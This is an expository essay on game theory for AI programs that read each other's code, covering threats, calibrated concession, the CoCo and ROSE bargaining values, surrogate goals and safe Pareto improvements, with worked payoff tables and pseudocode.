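Neither owner ruled out what happened. The target's owner mainly expected to meet a threatener that would adapt to her refusal. The threatener's owner thought it more likely than not that he would meet a refuser, but he thought the chance of meeting a target that would adapt to his threat was high enough to make the risk worth taking. For the most part, neither had to think the other foolish, because the discerning target is a best reply to a committed threatener and the selective threatener is a best reply to a refuser.

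DiGiovanni and colleagues give an example without threats, the Scheduling Game. Two people use AI assistants to arrange a meeting, and they meet only if both assistants choose the same slot out of three. Each person has a different favourite, and the remaining slot is a compromise that both like less than their favourite but more than not meeting.

| | Player 2 picks slot 1 | Player 2 picks slot 2 | Player 2 picks slot 3 |
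|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks slot 1 | (3, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Player 1 picks slot 2 | (0, 0) | (1, 3) | (0, 0) |
| Player 1 picks slot 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

Suppose player 1 thinks player 2 will probably submit a program that chooses slot 2 unless player 1's code reads "always slot 1", in which case it yields. This is a reasonable expectation, because such a program gets its owner's favourite slot from anyone willing to yield and avoids a clash with anyone who isn't. Much like the sparing threatener, it yields only to a program that can't respond.

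Player 1's best reply is to submit "always slot 1". If player 2 reasons the same way, she submits "always slot 2". The assistants choose different slots, so both players get 0, although they could have met in any of three slots.

Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 will submit either the program that gives way or "always slot 2". If he submits "always slot 1", he gets 3 in the first case and 0 in the second. If he submits any other program, he gets at most 1, because player 2's program will choose slot 2 in both cases. Submitting "always slot 1" is therefore worthwhile if he thinks the chance that she will submit the program that gives way is more than one in three.

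Both assistants can read each other's code perfectly and could have used that ability to settle on a slot. DiGiovanni and colleagues propose programs that renegotiate when their first choices clash. They acknowledge that subjective equilibrium is a much weaker requirement than Nash equilibrium, since different beliefs can justify very different programs. The example therefore shows that players who respond sensibly to their beliefs can end up with the worst outcome, but how likely this is depends on those beliefs.

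### Clashes when nobody is mistaken

In some bargaining games, commitments clash even if both players have accurate beliefs. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) builds on Schelling's view of bargaining as a struggle to convince the other side that one is committed. The economist Vincent Crawford first formalised this view in 1982. Two players divide something of value. Each can stay flexible or take a small loss to commit to a demand. A flexible player accepts whatever a committed player leaves. If both stay flexible, they divide the whole according to an existing arrangement. If both commit to demands that add up to more than the whole, they destroy it and get nothing.

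Pei shows that players who bargain only once never commit to demanding less than the whole. A player who commits to demanding no more than they would get under the existing arrangement gives something up to make the commitment and gains nothing. Once both players know that neither will do that, any intermediate demand is also a poor choice. A player considering a commitment to 70 per cent does better by committing to everything 70 per cent of the time and staying flexible otherwise.

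In one kind of equilibrium, one player commits and takes everything while the other stays flexible, much as in successful extortion. In another, both players randomise between the two. Suppose the existing arrangement is an equal split, and each player values the whole at 1 and half at 0.6. If committing lowers a player's payoff by 0.2, each commits half the time, and they clash in a quarter of cases. If the penalty is only 0.02, each commits 95 per cent of the time, they clash in about 90 per cent of cases, and their expected payoffs fall from 0.3 each to 0.03. Reducing the penalty hurts both players, because each has to be more likely to commit before the other is willing to stay flexible. This is a bad sign for programs, since adding a commitment to a program carries almost no penalty.

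Pei's main result is more encouraging, but it requires the players to bargain repeatedly, with each division becoming the starting point for the next. Patient players with low commitment costs can then reach an equilibrium in which both almost always commit to demanding exactly half.

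## Programs that concede with a calibrated probability

An unconditional refuser gives nobody a reason to threaten it, but its owner suffers the full harm when a threatener commits anyway. A discerning target avoids part of that harm, but lets threateners gain by committing. The target's program can also concede at random, just rarely enough that the threatener doesn't gain by making the threat. This approach, called calibrated concession, comes from a puzzle about dividing money.

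### Unfair offers

In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer suggests how to divide $10 and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder can expect very small offers if the proposer can see that they would accept any positive amount. A responder who rejects everything below $5 gives the proposer a reason to offer $5, but gets nothing from a proposer who offers $4, even if the two only disagree about what is fair.

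Eliezer Yudkowsky described a better rule in a novel, and the essay *Probabilistic Negotiation* restates it for a $10 split. Suppose the responder thinks an equal split is fair. If the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, so it would have done better by offering $5. If the proposer offers $1 and keeps $9, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/9, and the proposer again expects slightly less than $5.

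| Offer | Proposer keeps | Responder accepts with probability | Responder expects about |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | 1 | $5.00 |
| $4 | $6 | just under 5/6 | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | just under 5/7 | $2.14 |
| $2 | $8 | just under 5/8 | $1.25 |
| $1 | $9 | just under 5/9 | $0.56 |

The margin below each fraction should grow as the offers get worse. Otherwise, a proposer who has decided against offering $5 would have no reason to prefer offering $4 to offering $1. The rejections are meant only to remove the gain from being unfair, not to take revenge, and the responder still accepts the money more often than not.

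The principle behind the rule appeared earlier, without the lottery, in Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), which suggested accepting an unfair bargain only if it leaves the other side worse off than a fair one would. The later rule uses a lottery to create such bargains where none exists. People seem to do something similar by instinct. According to Yudkowsky's reference page on the Ultimatum Game, they almost always accept $5 in experiments and reject more often as offers fall below it.

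Although publishing a rule first gives the responder this much influence, a greedier rule can leave the responder worse off. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* suggested accepting with a probability equal to the square of the share on offer. The proposer's best reply is to offer two thirds of the money, which the responder accepts only four times in nine. The responder then expects $2.96 and the proposer $1.48, so both do worse than with an equal split. A less wasteful greedy rule, such as accepting only $9 or more, would work against a proposer who takes the rule as given. But that rule is itself an unfair demand, and the proposer can answer it with the same kind of lottery.

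The essay's author tried the rule on a boss who was about to give annual ratings. The author promised to stay at the company for certain after a top rating, with probability 90 per cent after an average one, 70 per cent after a below-average one, and 50 per cent after being placed on a performance improvement plan. The rating was average, and the author rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. The boss didn't watch the roll and had to trust the author to obey it. A program's opponent doesn't need that trust, because the program's code determines what it does with the random number.

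### From unfair offers to threats

The same reasoning works whenever somebody makes a demand. Let d be what the demander gains if the target gives in, and let F be the payoff that the target considers fair for the demander. As before, p is the probability that the demander punishes a refusal and c is what punishing costs the demander. If the target concedes with probability q, the demander expects qd − (1 − q)pc. This is less than F as long as

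q < (F + pc)/(d + pc).

In the Ultimatum Game, a rejected proposer loses only the deal, so pc is 0. If the proposer wants $6 and a fair share is $5, the limit on the probability of conceding is 5/6.

Chicken has a much higher limit. Suppose two drivers each get 0 if both swerve and −100 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. Tossing a coin to decide who goes straight would give each driver 2 on average, which both might consider fair. If one driver instead commits to going straight, F is 2, d is 5 and a refusal leaves the committed driver with −100, so the other driver should swerve with a probability below 102/105, or about 97.1 per cent. At 97 per cent, the committed driver expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than the 2 expected from the coin toss.

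The driver who follows this rule expects to lose 3.97. Never swerving would lose 100, while always swerving would lose only 1 but would reward the commitment with 5 every time.

In the running example, the target owes the threatener nothing, so F is 0 and the limit becomes pc/(d + pc). This is the same as the break-even share of conceding targets worked out earlier for a population, but here it limits how often a single target concedes when it randomises. To make the threat unprofitable, the target must concede with a probability below 1/5 if p is 0.5, and below 1/3 if punishment is certain.

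```
CALIBRATED (threatener_code):
    find p, the probability that threatener_code
        punishes REFUSER for refusing
    if 10 × p is not greater than 4: refuse
    otherwise:
        draw a random number r between 0 and 1
        if r is less than 0.95 × 2p/(4 + 2p): concede
        otherwise: refuse
```

The factor of 0.95 keeps the program under the limit. At p = 0.5 it concedes with probability 0.19, and a committed threatener expects 0.19 × 4 − 0.81 × 1 = −0.05. The threatener would not gain at any other value of p either, and its owner can check this from the formula. Like the discerning target, the program measures p on the refuser's text, so it refuses a selective threatener outright and loses nothing.

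The threatener must not be able to predict the target's random number. If it could, it would threaten only when the number was going to produce a concession, and would collect a payoff of 4 in 19 per cent of encounters without having to punish. To address the opposite worry, that the person rolling might cheat, the employee with the ten-sided die offered to publish a hash of a random seed beforehand, which would fix the result without revealing it. A program could do the same by keeping the seed out of the code that the threatener reads.

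### How much the rule saves

A target that uses calibrated concession loses q × (10p − 4) less on average than one that always refuses, since each concession replaces an expected loss of 10p with a loss of 4. The table shows the result when the target concedes as often as the limit allows. In the last two rows, the threatener is assumed to lose 20 instead of 2 when it punishes.

| Threatener's loss from punishing | Punishment probability | Limit on conceding | Target's expected loss at the limit | Target's expected loss if it always refuses |
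|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1/5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 8 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 5/7 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 20 | 1 | 5/6 | 5 | 10 |

The rule does best when punishment would be ruinous for both sides. In Chicken it avoids 97 crashes in 100, and when punishment is certain and the threatener loses 20 by punishing, it halves the target's loss. It does little against the randomised threat in the first row, where the threatener loses little by punishing. The target can concede to that threat only one time in five, and each concession reduces its loss by only 1. If the threatener lowers p to just above 0.4, the target loses nearly as much by conceding as by refusing.

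The saving also weakens deterrence. A committed threatener loses 1 on average by threatening a refuser but only 0.05 by threatening the calibrated program above. This matters if some other targets always concede and the threatener can't choose whom to threaten. Committed threats then have a positive average payoff if more than 20 per cent of targets always concede and the rest are refusers. If the rest run the calibrated program, a little over 1 per cent is enough.

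In the discussion under his 2013 post, Yudkowsky pointed out that a few exploitable agents in a population can make unfair demands profitable again unless everyone else refuses such demands often enough. In the threat game, this means counting the exploitable targets towards the limit. If 5 per cent of targets always concede, the rest can concede with a probability of at most about 0.16, so that the overall share of concessions stays below 1/5. An owner whose target concedes more often than that is in effect relying on other owners to deter threats.

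### Unknown payoffs and repeated demands

The limit depends on the threatener's payoffs, and the target can read p from the code but not what the threatener's owner gains or loses. Suppose the target believes that the threatener loses 2 by punishing when the true figure is 1. At p = 0.5, the threatener expects 0.19 × 4 − 0.81 × 0.5, or about 0.36, so it now gains by threatening. This gives the threatener's owner a reason to make the loss from punishing look large. Normally a threatener would want that loss to look small, since this makes an uncommitted threat easier to believe.

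The target can respond by choosing a concession rate low enough for every set of payoffs it considers plausible. If the concession might be worth as much as 6 to the threatener and punishing might cost as little as 1, the limit at p = 0.5 falls to 1/13. If the target knows nothing about the payoffs, it should never concede, which is the same as unconditional refusal. Much of the rule's benefit therefore depends on information the target may not have.

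Repeated demands cause a different problem. Suppose the proposer in the Ultimatum Game starts by offering $1 and raises the offer by $1 after each rejection, while the responder applies the rule afresh each time. Each offer the proposer gets to make earns them about $5 on average, and their expected total is about $8.33, which leaves the responder with an average of $1.67.

Refusing every unfair offer after the first doesn't solve this. The proposer can offer $1, and then $5 if the responder refuses, and keep an average of 9 × 5/9 + 5 × 4/9 = $7.22. The responder has to draw the random number only once, on a final offer, and refuse any later offer if the draw comes out as a refusal. It will then sometimes turn down a better offer that the proposer makes for a good reason, such as learning something new about what the deal is worth. The responder often can't distinguish such an offer from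 a tactic.

A threatener can use the same trick. Suppose it makes its demand five times and randomly decides whether to punish only after the fifth refusal. If the target concedes with probability 0.19 each time, it has a 65 per cent chance of conceding at some point, and the threatener's expected payoff is 2.26. The limit of 1/5 therefore has to apply to the target's total chance of conceding across all the demands.

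### Different ideas of fairness

Two sides can both try to be fair and still disagree. Yudkowsky's 2013 post used four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator nothing. Cooperating throughout gives each player 12, and defecting throughout gives each 8. Suppose the other player offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one if you cooperate in all four. You would get 9 and the other player 14. Accepting would gain you 1 over mutual defection, but then everyone who could read your code would offer you only that deal.

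Suppose the other player honestly believes that (10.5, 13) is fair. Agreeing to it would reward people for adopting a convenient idea of fairness. You can agree to (10, 11) without creating that reward, because the other player gets less than the 12 you were offering. The other player can accept it for the same reason, since you get less than the 10.5 they consider fair. Each side thinks the deal is unfair, but both get more than the 8 they would get by defecting.

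*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) turns this into a formal procedure. Each player specifies the set of outcomes in which they don't consider themselves exploited. The players then choose an outcome that lies in all of these sets, such that no other outcome in all of them is better for everyone. The post proves that such an outcome exists if each player has some acceptable response to whatever the others do and those responses vary smoothly enough.

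In one of its examples, mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives 0. Each player thinks they deserve 1.1 while the other gets 0.8. A player who gets less than 1.1 insists that the other's 0.8 be reduced by 0.1 times the shortfall. Both players' conditions are met when each gets about 0.77, so they lose almost a quarter of the possible gain because their claims conflict.

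In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong proposed a less wasteful rule, which gives each player what the *other* considers that player's fair share. In the example above, the payoffs would be (10.5, 12), which is better for both than (10, 11). Neither player can gain by claiming more, because a player's claim affects only the other's payoff. But for the same reason, a player can lower the other's payoff without lowering their own, out of spite or as leverage. Under Yudkowsky's version, each step away from fairness slightly lowers the demander's own payoff, which gives even a slightly spiteful player a reason to demand only a fair share. The choice between the two rules depends on how far the players trust each other not to punish when punishing doesn't reduce their own payoff.

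Disagreement does more damage in the threat game. Suppose the threatener's owner sincerely believes that the target's owner owes him 4, while she thinks she owes nothing. With p = 0.5 and the calibrated program above, about 40 per cent of their encounters (0.81 × 0.5) end in punishment. If she accepts that she owes him 1, she can raise her chance of conceding to just under 2/5, which makes punishment less common.

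### Threateners that don't respond

Conceding with a calibrated probability removes the incentive to threaten only if the threatener's owner chooses his program based on the target's policy. Because the two programs are submitted at the same time, he may ignore her policy for the same reason that she ignores his, and submit a committed threatener anyway.

The rule still limits the damage when the threatener ignores it, but the amount varies greatly between games. A driver facing a committed opponent in Chicken loses 3.97 instead of 100, which is a good reason to prefer the rule to always refusing. In the running example, the calibrated program loses 4.81 instead of 5. The objection therefore refutes the claim that calibrated concession would end threats, but there is still a strong case for the rule where a clash would be disastrous for both sides.

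### How the power to harm raises the fair share

The target chooses the value of F in the formula for the limit. Under the standard theory of bargaining, F in the threat game should not be 0, although 0 seems a natural choice.

John Nash's 1950 bargaining theory starts from a disagreement point, which is what the two players get if they fail to agree, and picks the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over it. In 1953 he let the players choose the disagreement point. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) explains that each player first names what Nash called a threat, the strategy they would follow if talks failed. The players then apply the bargaining solution, using the payoffs from these threats as the disagreement point. They never carry out the threats, but each chooses one that will shift the agreement in their favour.

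Kalai and Kalai show that the theory becomes much simpler if players can pay each other and value money equally at every level. All the main solutions from the 1950s and 1960s then agree. The players choose whatever maximises their combined payoff and divide the gain over the disagreement point equally. Let T be the highest total they can reach and let t₁ and t₂ be the disagreement payoffs. Player 1 then receives

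t₁ + (T − t₁ − t₂)/2 = T/2 + (t₁ − t₂)/2.

T doesn't depend on the threats, so player 1 wants a threat that maximizes t₁ − t₂, and player 2 wants one that minimizes it. They are therefore playing a zero-sum game over this difference. If V is the value of that game when both play optimally, player 1 receives (T + V)/2 and player 2 receives (T − V)/2. Kalai and Kalai call these payoffs the "coco" value, for "cooperative-competitive", because the formula splits any game into one where the players share all their interests and one where they share none.

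Their example has two hot-dog vendors. The airport has 80 customers and the beach has 200. Player 1 makes $3 per customer and player 2 makes $1, and they divide the customers equally if they set up in the same place. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and make $300 and $100. If player 1 went to the beach and player 2 went to the airport, they would make $680 in total. In the zero-sum game, both would go to the beach, where player 1 would be $200 ahead. Player 1 should therefore end up with (680 + 200)/2 = $440 and player 2 with $240. Player 1 earns $600 at the beach and pays player 2 $160 for staying away.

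This seems a sensible way for vendors to settle a dispute, but the same formula also rewards extortion. In the threat game, the highest total is 0, because a concession only moves 4 from one player to the other. In the zero-sum game, the threatener punishes and the target refuses, which leaves the threatener at −2 and the target at −10. The difference is 8, so the threatener's CoCo value is

(0 + 8)/2 = (10 − 2)/2 = 4,

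and the target's is −4. It is a coincidence that this equals the demand, since the formula uses only the harm of 10 and the cost of 2. If punishment did 20 units of harm, the threatener's value would be 9.

The pseudonymous writer Diffractor objects in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* that anyone who adopts this standard gives everyone else a reason to invent worse ways to hurt people. If a player gains a new option that it is indifferent to using, but that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid, it earns $500 without having to use the option.

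To avoid this result, one has to reject something that the CoCo value assumes. Kalai and Kalai report that it is the only solution that satisfies five conditions:

- The players' combined payoff is as high as possible.
- A player who gets more than the other in every outcome also has the higher value.
- Adding a fixed amount to a player's payoffs adds the same amount to that player's value.
- Adding a strategy that merely mixes existing ones changes nothing.
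- Gaining a new strategy never lowers a player's value.

Diffractor rejects the last condition, that gaining an option should never leave a player worse off. In Chicken, a driver whose car was built without a steering wheel can't swerve, so any sensible opponent will. If someone fits a steering wheel, the opponent can insist that this driver sometimes swerve too. Similarly, a target might pay someone whom bad luck had locked into harming it, but not someone who could simply choose not to. Kalai and Kalai defend the condition on the ground that an arbiter should not penalise players for revealing more options. That makes sense when the new option is another place to sell hot dogs, but is much less attractive when it is a way to harm the other player.

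One commenter on Diffractor's post still defended the CoCo value, arguing that a player free to choose any policy should choose the disagreement policy that brings the best agreement, even if they would not want to carry it out afterwards. This is the reasoning behind the committed threatener, and anyone who can submit a program can act on it. *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) also links the value closely to older theory by applying a similar decomposition to bargaining solutions and deriving Nash's 1950 solution from it.

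Diffractor's first alternative was to require a disagreement point that neither player would want to depart from, such as a Nash equilibrium or a correlated equilibrium, in which the players coordinate through a shared source of randomness. The threatener could then no longer name a punishment that it would regret. But games often have many such equilibria, and Diffractor had no principled way to choose among them. In the threat game, for example, refusal without punishment and concession under threat are both equilibria of the base game, and the threatener's fair share is 0 or 4 depending on which one the players fall back on.

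### The ROSE value

Diffractor next proposed the ROSE value ("random-order surplus extraction"). It keeps the equal split but replaces the contest over whose payoff is higher with an imagined coin toss that gives one player the initiative. She chooses a strategy and assumes that the other player will reply selfishly unless she pays him not to. She then pays him just enough to choose the reply that maximises their combined payoff, and keeps the rest.

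Let S₁ be the most that player 1 can keep in this way. For each of her strategies, one takes the highest total that player 2's reply could produce and subtracts the highest payoff that player 2 could get by replying selfishly. S₁ is the largest of these differences, and S₂ is the same quantity for player 2. Whoever lacks the initiative gets the rest of T. Averaging over the coin toss gives player 1

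(T + S₁ − S₂)/2.

This has the same form as the CoCo value, with S₁ − S₂ in place of V, but a more destructive weapon no longer helps the player who uses it. If player 1 uses a weapon that lowers player 2's payoff by 1,000 whatever player 2 does, the highest total and player 2's best selfish payoff both fall by 1,000, so the amount player 1 can keep stays the same.

In the running example, suppose first that the threatener cannot make its decision to punish depend on the target's move. If it does nothing, the highest total and the target's best selfish payoff are both 0, so the difference is 0. If it punishes regardless, the total is −12 and the target's best payoff is −10, so the difference is −2. The threatener's S is therefore 0. The target's S is also 0, which it gets by refusing. The ROSE value is (0, 0), while the CoCo value of the same game is still (4, −4).

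Diffractor proved this kind of resistance in general, for any number of players. Nobody's ROSE value changes if every player gets free buttons that destroy up to any fixed amount of another player's payoff and can be pressed alongside any move. Another proof shows that no player's ROSE value is less than they could secure alone. In the special case where one player acts and the other can only pay, the ROSE value is the only solution that meets a short list of conditions, including resistance to these buttons. Diffractor found no equally convincing argument for games in which both players act.

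The theorem covers only buttons that do the same damage whatever the other player does. Diffractor acknowledges that conditional threats still work, and extortion depends on them. If the threatener can plan to punish the target only for refusing, the target's best selfish payoff is −4, from conceding. The highest total is still 0, so the threatener's S rises to 4 and the ROSE value becomes (2, −2). Without side payments, the programs could reach this value if the target conceded half the time.

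Even so, the amount of harm matters much less under the ROSE value than under the CoCo value. If punishment did 100 units of harm instead of 10, the CoCo value would award the threatener 49, while the ROSE value would still award it 2, half of what it could gain by winning outright. A threatener therefore still has a reason to acquire a weapon that works, but no reason to then build a more harmful one.

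The ROSE value can leave an honest seller with no profit. Suppose a baker has baked a loaf that he can give to a customer or throw away. Throwing it away gains him nothing, so his best selfish payoff is 0, and the ROSE value gives the whole benefit of the loaf to the customer, who would pay him perhaps a cent. If they strike a deal before he buys the ingredients, the customer has to cover the cost, but he still makes no profit. The CoCo value would split the benefit equally. The ROSE value treats the baker's refusal to hand over the bread much as it treats a threat to destroy something, because both lower the other player's payoff without benefiting the player who carries them out.

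The choice of standard has a large effect on a calibrated program, because F determines how often it can concede.

| Standard for the threatener's fair share | F | Limit on conceding at p = 0.5 | Limit at p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the threatener would get if nobody could make threats | 0 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| ROSE value, with punishment only after a refusal | 2 | 3/5 | 2/3 |
| CoCo value | 4 | 1 | 1 |

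An owner who adopts the CoCo value gets a program that can concede every time, because the whole demand is fair by that standard. Under the ROSE value, the threatener can expect a payoff of almost 2 from making the threat. Only the first standard removes the whole gain, but like Elhauge's test for contrived threats, it requires the target to know what the other party would have done in a world without threats, and the other party's code doesn't contain that information.

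## Programs that redirect or renegotiate threats

The target programs described so far differ in how often they concede. When one refuses a committed threatener, its owner still risks the full harm. A program can also concede just as often but change what happens after it refuses, so that a failed threat does less damage.

### Threatening something harmless

Suppose the threatener can also burn 2 of its own payoff without affecting the target. Nobody would normally threaten to do this, but the target's owner can write her program to respond to this threat exactly as it would to a threat of real punishment. Burning and punishing each reduce the threatener's payoff by 2, so the threatener loses nothing by making the harmless threat instead.

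The target's program then has a surrogate goal: to stop the threatener from burning its money. On its page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post, and Eliezer Yudkowsky independently proposed something similar.

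An owner can add a surrogate goal to any target program. In the code below, ORIGINAL is whatever program she would otherwise have submitted.

```
REDIRECTING (threatener_code):
    if threatener_code would burn 2 after a refusal:
        copy threatener_code, replacing "burn 2" with "punish"
        do what ORIGINAL does on reading the copy
    otherwise:
        do what ORIGINAL does on reading threatener_code
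```

Suppose a committed threatener burns 2 with probability 0.5 after a refusal. The redirecting program replaces the burning with a punishment in the version ORIGINAL reads, so ORIGINAL responds to the familiar threat. If ORIGINAL concedes, the threatener collects 4 as usual. If ORIGINAL refuses, the threatener burns 2 half the time, and the target's owner loses nothing.

| Original program | Payoffs after a real threat | Payoffs after a surrogate threat |
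|---|---|---|
| Discerning target | (4, −4) | (4, −4) |
| Calibrated program, conceding with probability 0.19 | (−0.05, −4.81) | (−0.05, −0.76) |
| Unconditional refuser | (−1, −5) | (−1, 0) |

The threatener's payoffs are the same in both columns, so it keeps all its leverage. The target's owner benefits only when her program refuses. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, the post that introduced the term, explicitly acknowledges that the target may still hand over resources and that the threatener may become more powerful as a result.

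Redirection also works only on threats. A bank that repossesses a house wants the house, so it would not agree to burn money instead, no matter how low the borrower's program ranked that outcome.

### Choosing a surrogate goal

In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob can extort her by threatening to kill her. She changes her goals so that she also cares intensely that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across exists. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Such spheres hardly ever occur, so the new goal doesn't interfere with the rest of Alice's life. She could be safer still if she cared only about spheres that someone makes to carry out a threat, but she would then need a reliable way to tell threats from ordinary offers of trade.

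The surrogate goal should also be unrelated to the original one. If Alice chose "prevent murder", a death threat would target both goals. Even if she chose the sphere, Bob might threaten both to make it and to kill her, to put as much pressure on her as possible. Baumann proposes that Alice care more about larger spheres, so that Bob can increase the pressure by threatening to make a bigger one.

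All this depends on Bob believing that Alice's new goal is real. If he thinks it is a ruse, he will threaten her life as before. She is no worse off than if she had never adopted the goal, because she still responds to death threats the same way. But once she has adopted it, she has a reason to hide it, since anyone who knows about the spheres can use them to threaten her. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it. In a program game, the threatener's program can read the target's code and check whether it treats both threats alike.

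If the target treats real and surrogate threats equally, the threatener has no reason to prefer the harmless surrogate. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, suggest making the target slightly less likely to give in to real threats. If the target concedes to every surrogate threat but refuses one real threat in twenty, a committed threatener expects 4 from a surrogate threat and 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 1 = 3.75 from a real one. The drawback is that the target will also sometimes refuse real threats from a threatener who overlooks the surrogate goal.

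The owner could instead have her program respond to a slightly smaller surrogate threat, such as the burning of 1.8 rather than 2. This makes threats a little more attractive in general. At p = 0.5, the share of targets that must concede for the threatener to break even falls from 20 per cent to about 18 per cent.

Baumann argues that a surrogate goal should leave threats as attractive as before. If it makes them more attractive, it invites extortion. If it makes them less attractive, threateners have a reason to punish people for adopting surrogate goals, and they would have to direct that punishment at the original goal. He therefore treats surrogate goals differently from a commitment never to give in, which openly harms threateners.

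Keeping threats equally attractive is difficult when the target doesn't know how much the threatener would lose by carrying them out. Baumann lists this private information as a key obstacle in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, and models it in *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019), where only the threatener knows its losses, for instance in reputation, from carrying out each kind of threat. Suppose the target's owner assumes that the threatener would lose 2 by punishing, and chooses the burning of 2 as the surrogate. A threatener that would lose only 1 by punishing will still make the real threat, because it would lose more by burning. A threatener that would lose 3 by punishing will switch to burning, but it will also threaten more readily, because its break-even share at p = 0.5 falls from 27 per cent to 20 per cent.

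### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. To know whether an agreement would be a Pareto improvement, players usually have to predict what would happen without it, and they may disagree. If each driver in Chicken expects the other to swerve, neither will agree to toss a coin to decide who goes straight.

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how programs play that leaves no player worse off than the original programs would have, whatever those were, so it doesn't require predicting which programs the players would have chosen. In the notation of DiGiovanni and colleagues, let f be a rule that replaces each player's program with a new one, and let U(p) be the payoffs from a pair of programs p. Then f is a safe Pareto improvement if U(f(p)) is at least as good as U(p) for both players and every pair p, and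 better for at least one player for some pair. In their example, two parties that would otherwise fight over territory instead accept a lottery in which each wins the territory with the probability that it would have won the war.

The concept comes from Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (2022). In their setup, players send representatives to play a game for them and trust the representatives' skill. By default, each player tells their representative to play as well as possible. The players could instead agree to restrict the strategies the representatives consider and to have them value outcomes differently from how the players do. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether the players can be sure of gaining from such an agreement without assigning probabilities to what the representatives will do.

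Their answer relies on two assumptions about how the outcomes of different games are related. First, removing a strictly dominated action, meaning one that is worse than some alternative whatever the other player does, should not change how anyone plays. Second, players should play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of each player's payoffs.

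*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates the assumptions with three versions of Chicken. The first version contains a strictly dominated action, and removing it gives the second. Doubling every payoff in the second and adding 4 gives the third. Whatever the players would have done in the first version, they should do the equivalent in the third. Each outcome of the third is better for both players than the corresponding outcome of the first, so both should prefer the third, even if they have no idea whether they would crash.

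A surrogate goal can work in the same way. Suppose both owners agree to replace "punish" with "burn 2", and the target's program values burning at −10. The programs face the same choices as before, so they should make the same ones. For the owners, a punished refusal changes from (−2, −10) to (−2, 0), and a punished concession changes from (2, −14) to (2, −4). The unpunished outcomes stay the same, so neither owner can end up worse off than before.

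This doesn't prove that the owners should accept the arrangement. As Oesterheld has pointed out, a change that improves on the default may still be worse than some other alternative. For example, the target's owner might prefer a program that refuses all surrogate threats.

### A program that renegotiates

DiGiovanni and colleagues build safe Pareto improvements into programs. Each player starts with a default program, the one they would have submitted anyway, and adds a rule for replacing bad outcomes with better ones.

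```
RENEGOTIATOR (other_code):
1   if other_code is also a renegotiation program:
2       outcome = what the two default programs would do
            against each other
3       if both players' rules replace outcome
            with the same outcome:
4           play my part of the replacement
5       otherwise:
6           play my part of outcome
7   otherwise:
8       do what my default program does on reading other_code
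```

Line 1 checks whether the other program has the same structure. If it doesn't, the program skips to line 8 and behaves as if it had no renegotiation rule. Line 2 computes how the two default programs would have played. If the defaults are a committed threatener and an unconditional refuser, they clash, with average payoffs of (−1, −5).

Line 3 applies each player's rule to that result. A rule may return only replacements that leave both players at least as well off. If both rules return the same replacement, line 4 carries it out. Otherwise, line 6 carries out the clash. Both players therefore do at least as well with these additions as without them, whatever their default programs are.

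Line 3 is the weak point because many outcomes are better for both owners than a clash. The threatener's owner would like to replace (−1, −5) with (4, −4), while the target's owner would prefer (0, 0). If each program accepts only its owner's preferred replacement, the clash still happens. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the "SPI selection problem", where SPI stands for safe Pareto improvement.

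DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of the problem by letting each program specify a set of acceptable replacements for the default outcome. If the two sets overlap, a selection rule fixed in advance picks an outcome from the overlap, chosen so that no other outcome there is better for both players. If the sets don't overlap, the default outcome stands. Each program's set can also depend on how the other program chooses its own. Otherwise, a player who added a compromise for stubborn opponents might get that compromise even against an opponent who would have accepted a deal better for the player.

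### What renegotiation guarantees

An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. In the threat game, the efficient outcomes are those without punishment, which range from (0, 0) to (4, −4). Each player's worst efficient payoff is therefore 0 for the threatener and −4 for the target. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this pair of payoffs the "Pareto meet minimum" and prove that, under certain assumptions, players have no reason to reject programs that guarantee each of them at least this much.

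In a clash, each program reaches the guarantee by adding outcomes to its set. The threatener's program adds every outcome that gives the target exactly −4 and the threatener at least 0. The target's program adds every outcome that gives the threatener exactly 0 and the target at least −4. If the sets otherwise have nothing in common, they now overlap at (0, −4). The programs could produce these payoffs on average if the target concedes with probability 1/6 and the threatener punishes a refusal with probability 0.4.

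Renegotiation stops at (0, −4), although (0, 0) would be better for the target and no worse for the threatener. If the threatener's program accepted (0, 0) after every clash, the target would lose nothing by refusing and would never concede. At (0, −4), the target loses as much by refusing as by conceding, so renegotiation gives it no incentive to refuse. The target's program has a similar reason to hold the threatener to 0. If it allowed the threatener 1 after a clash, the threatener would do better by threatening a refuser than by leaving it alone.

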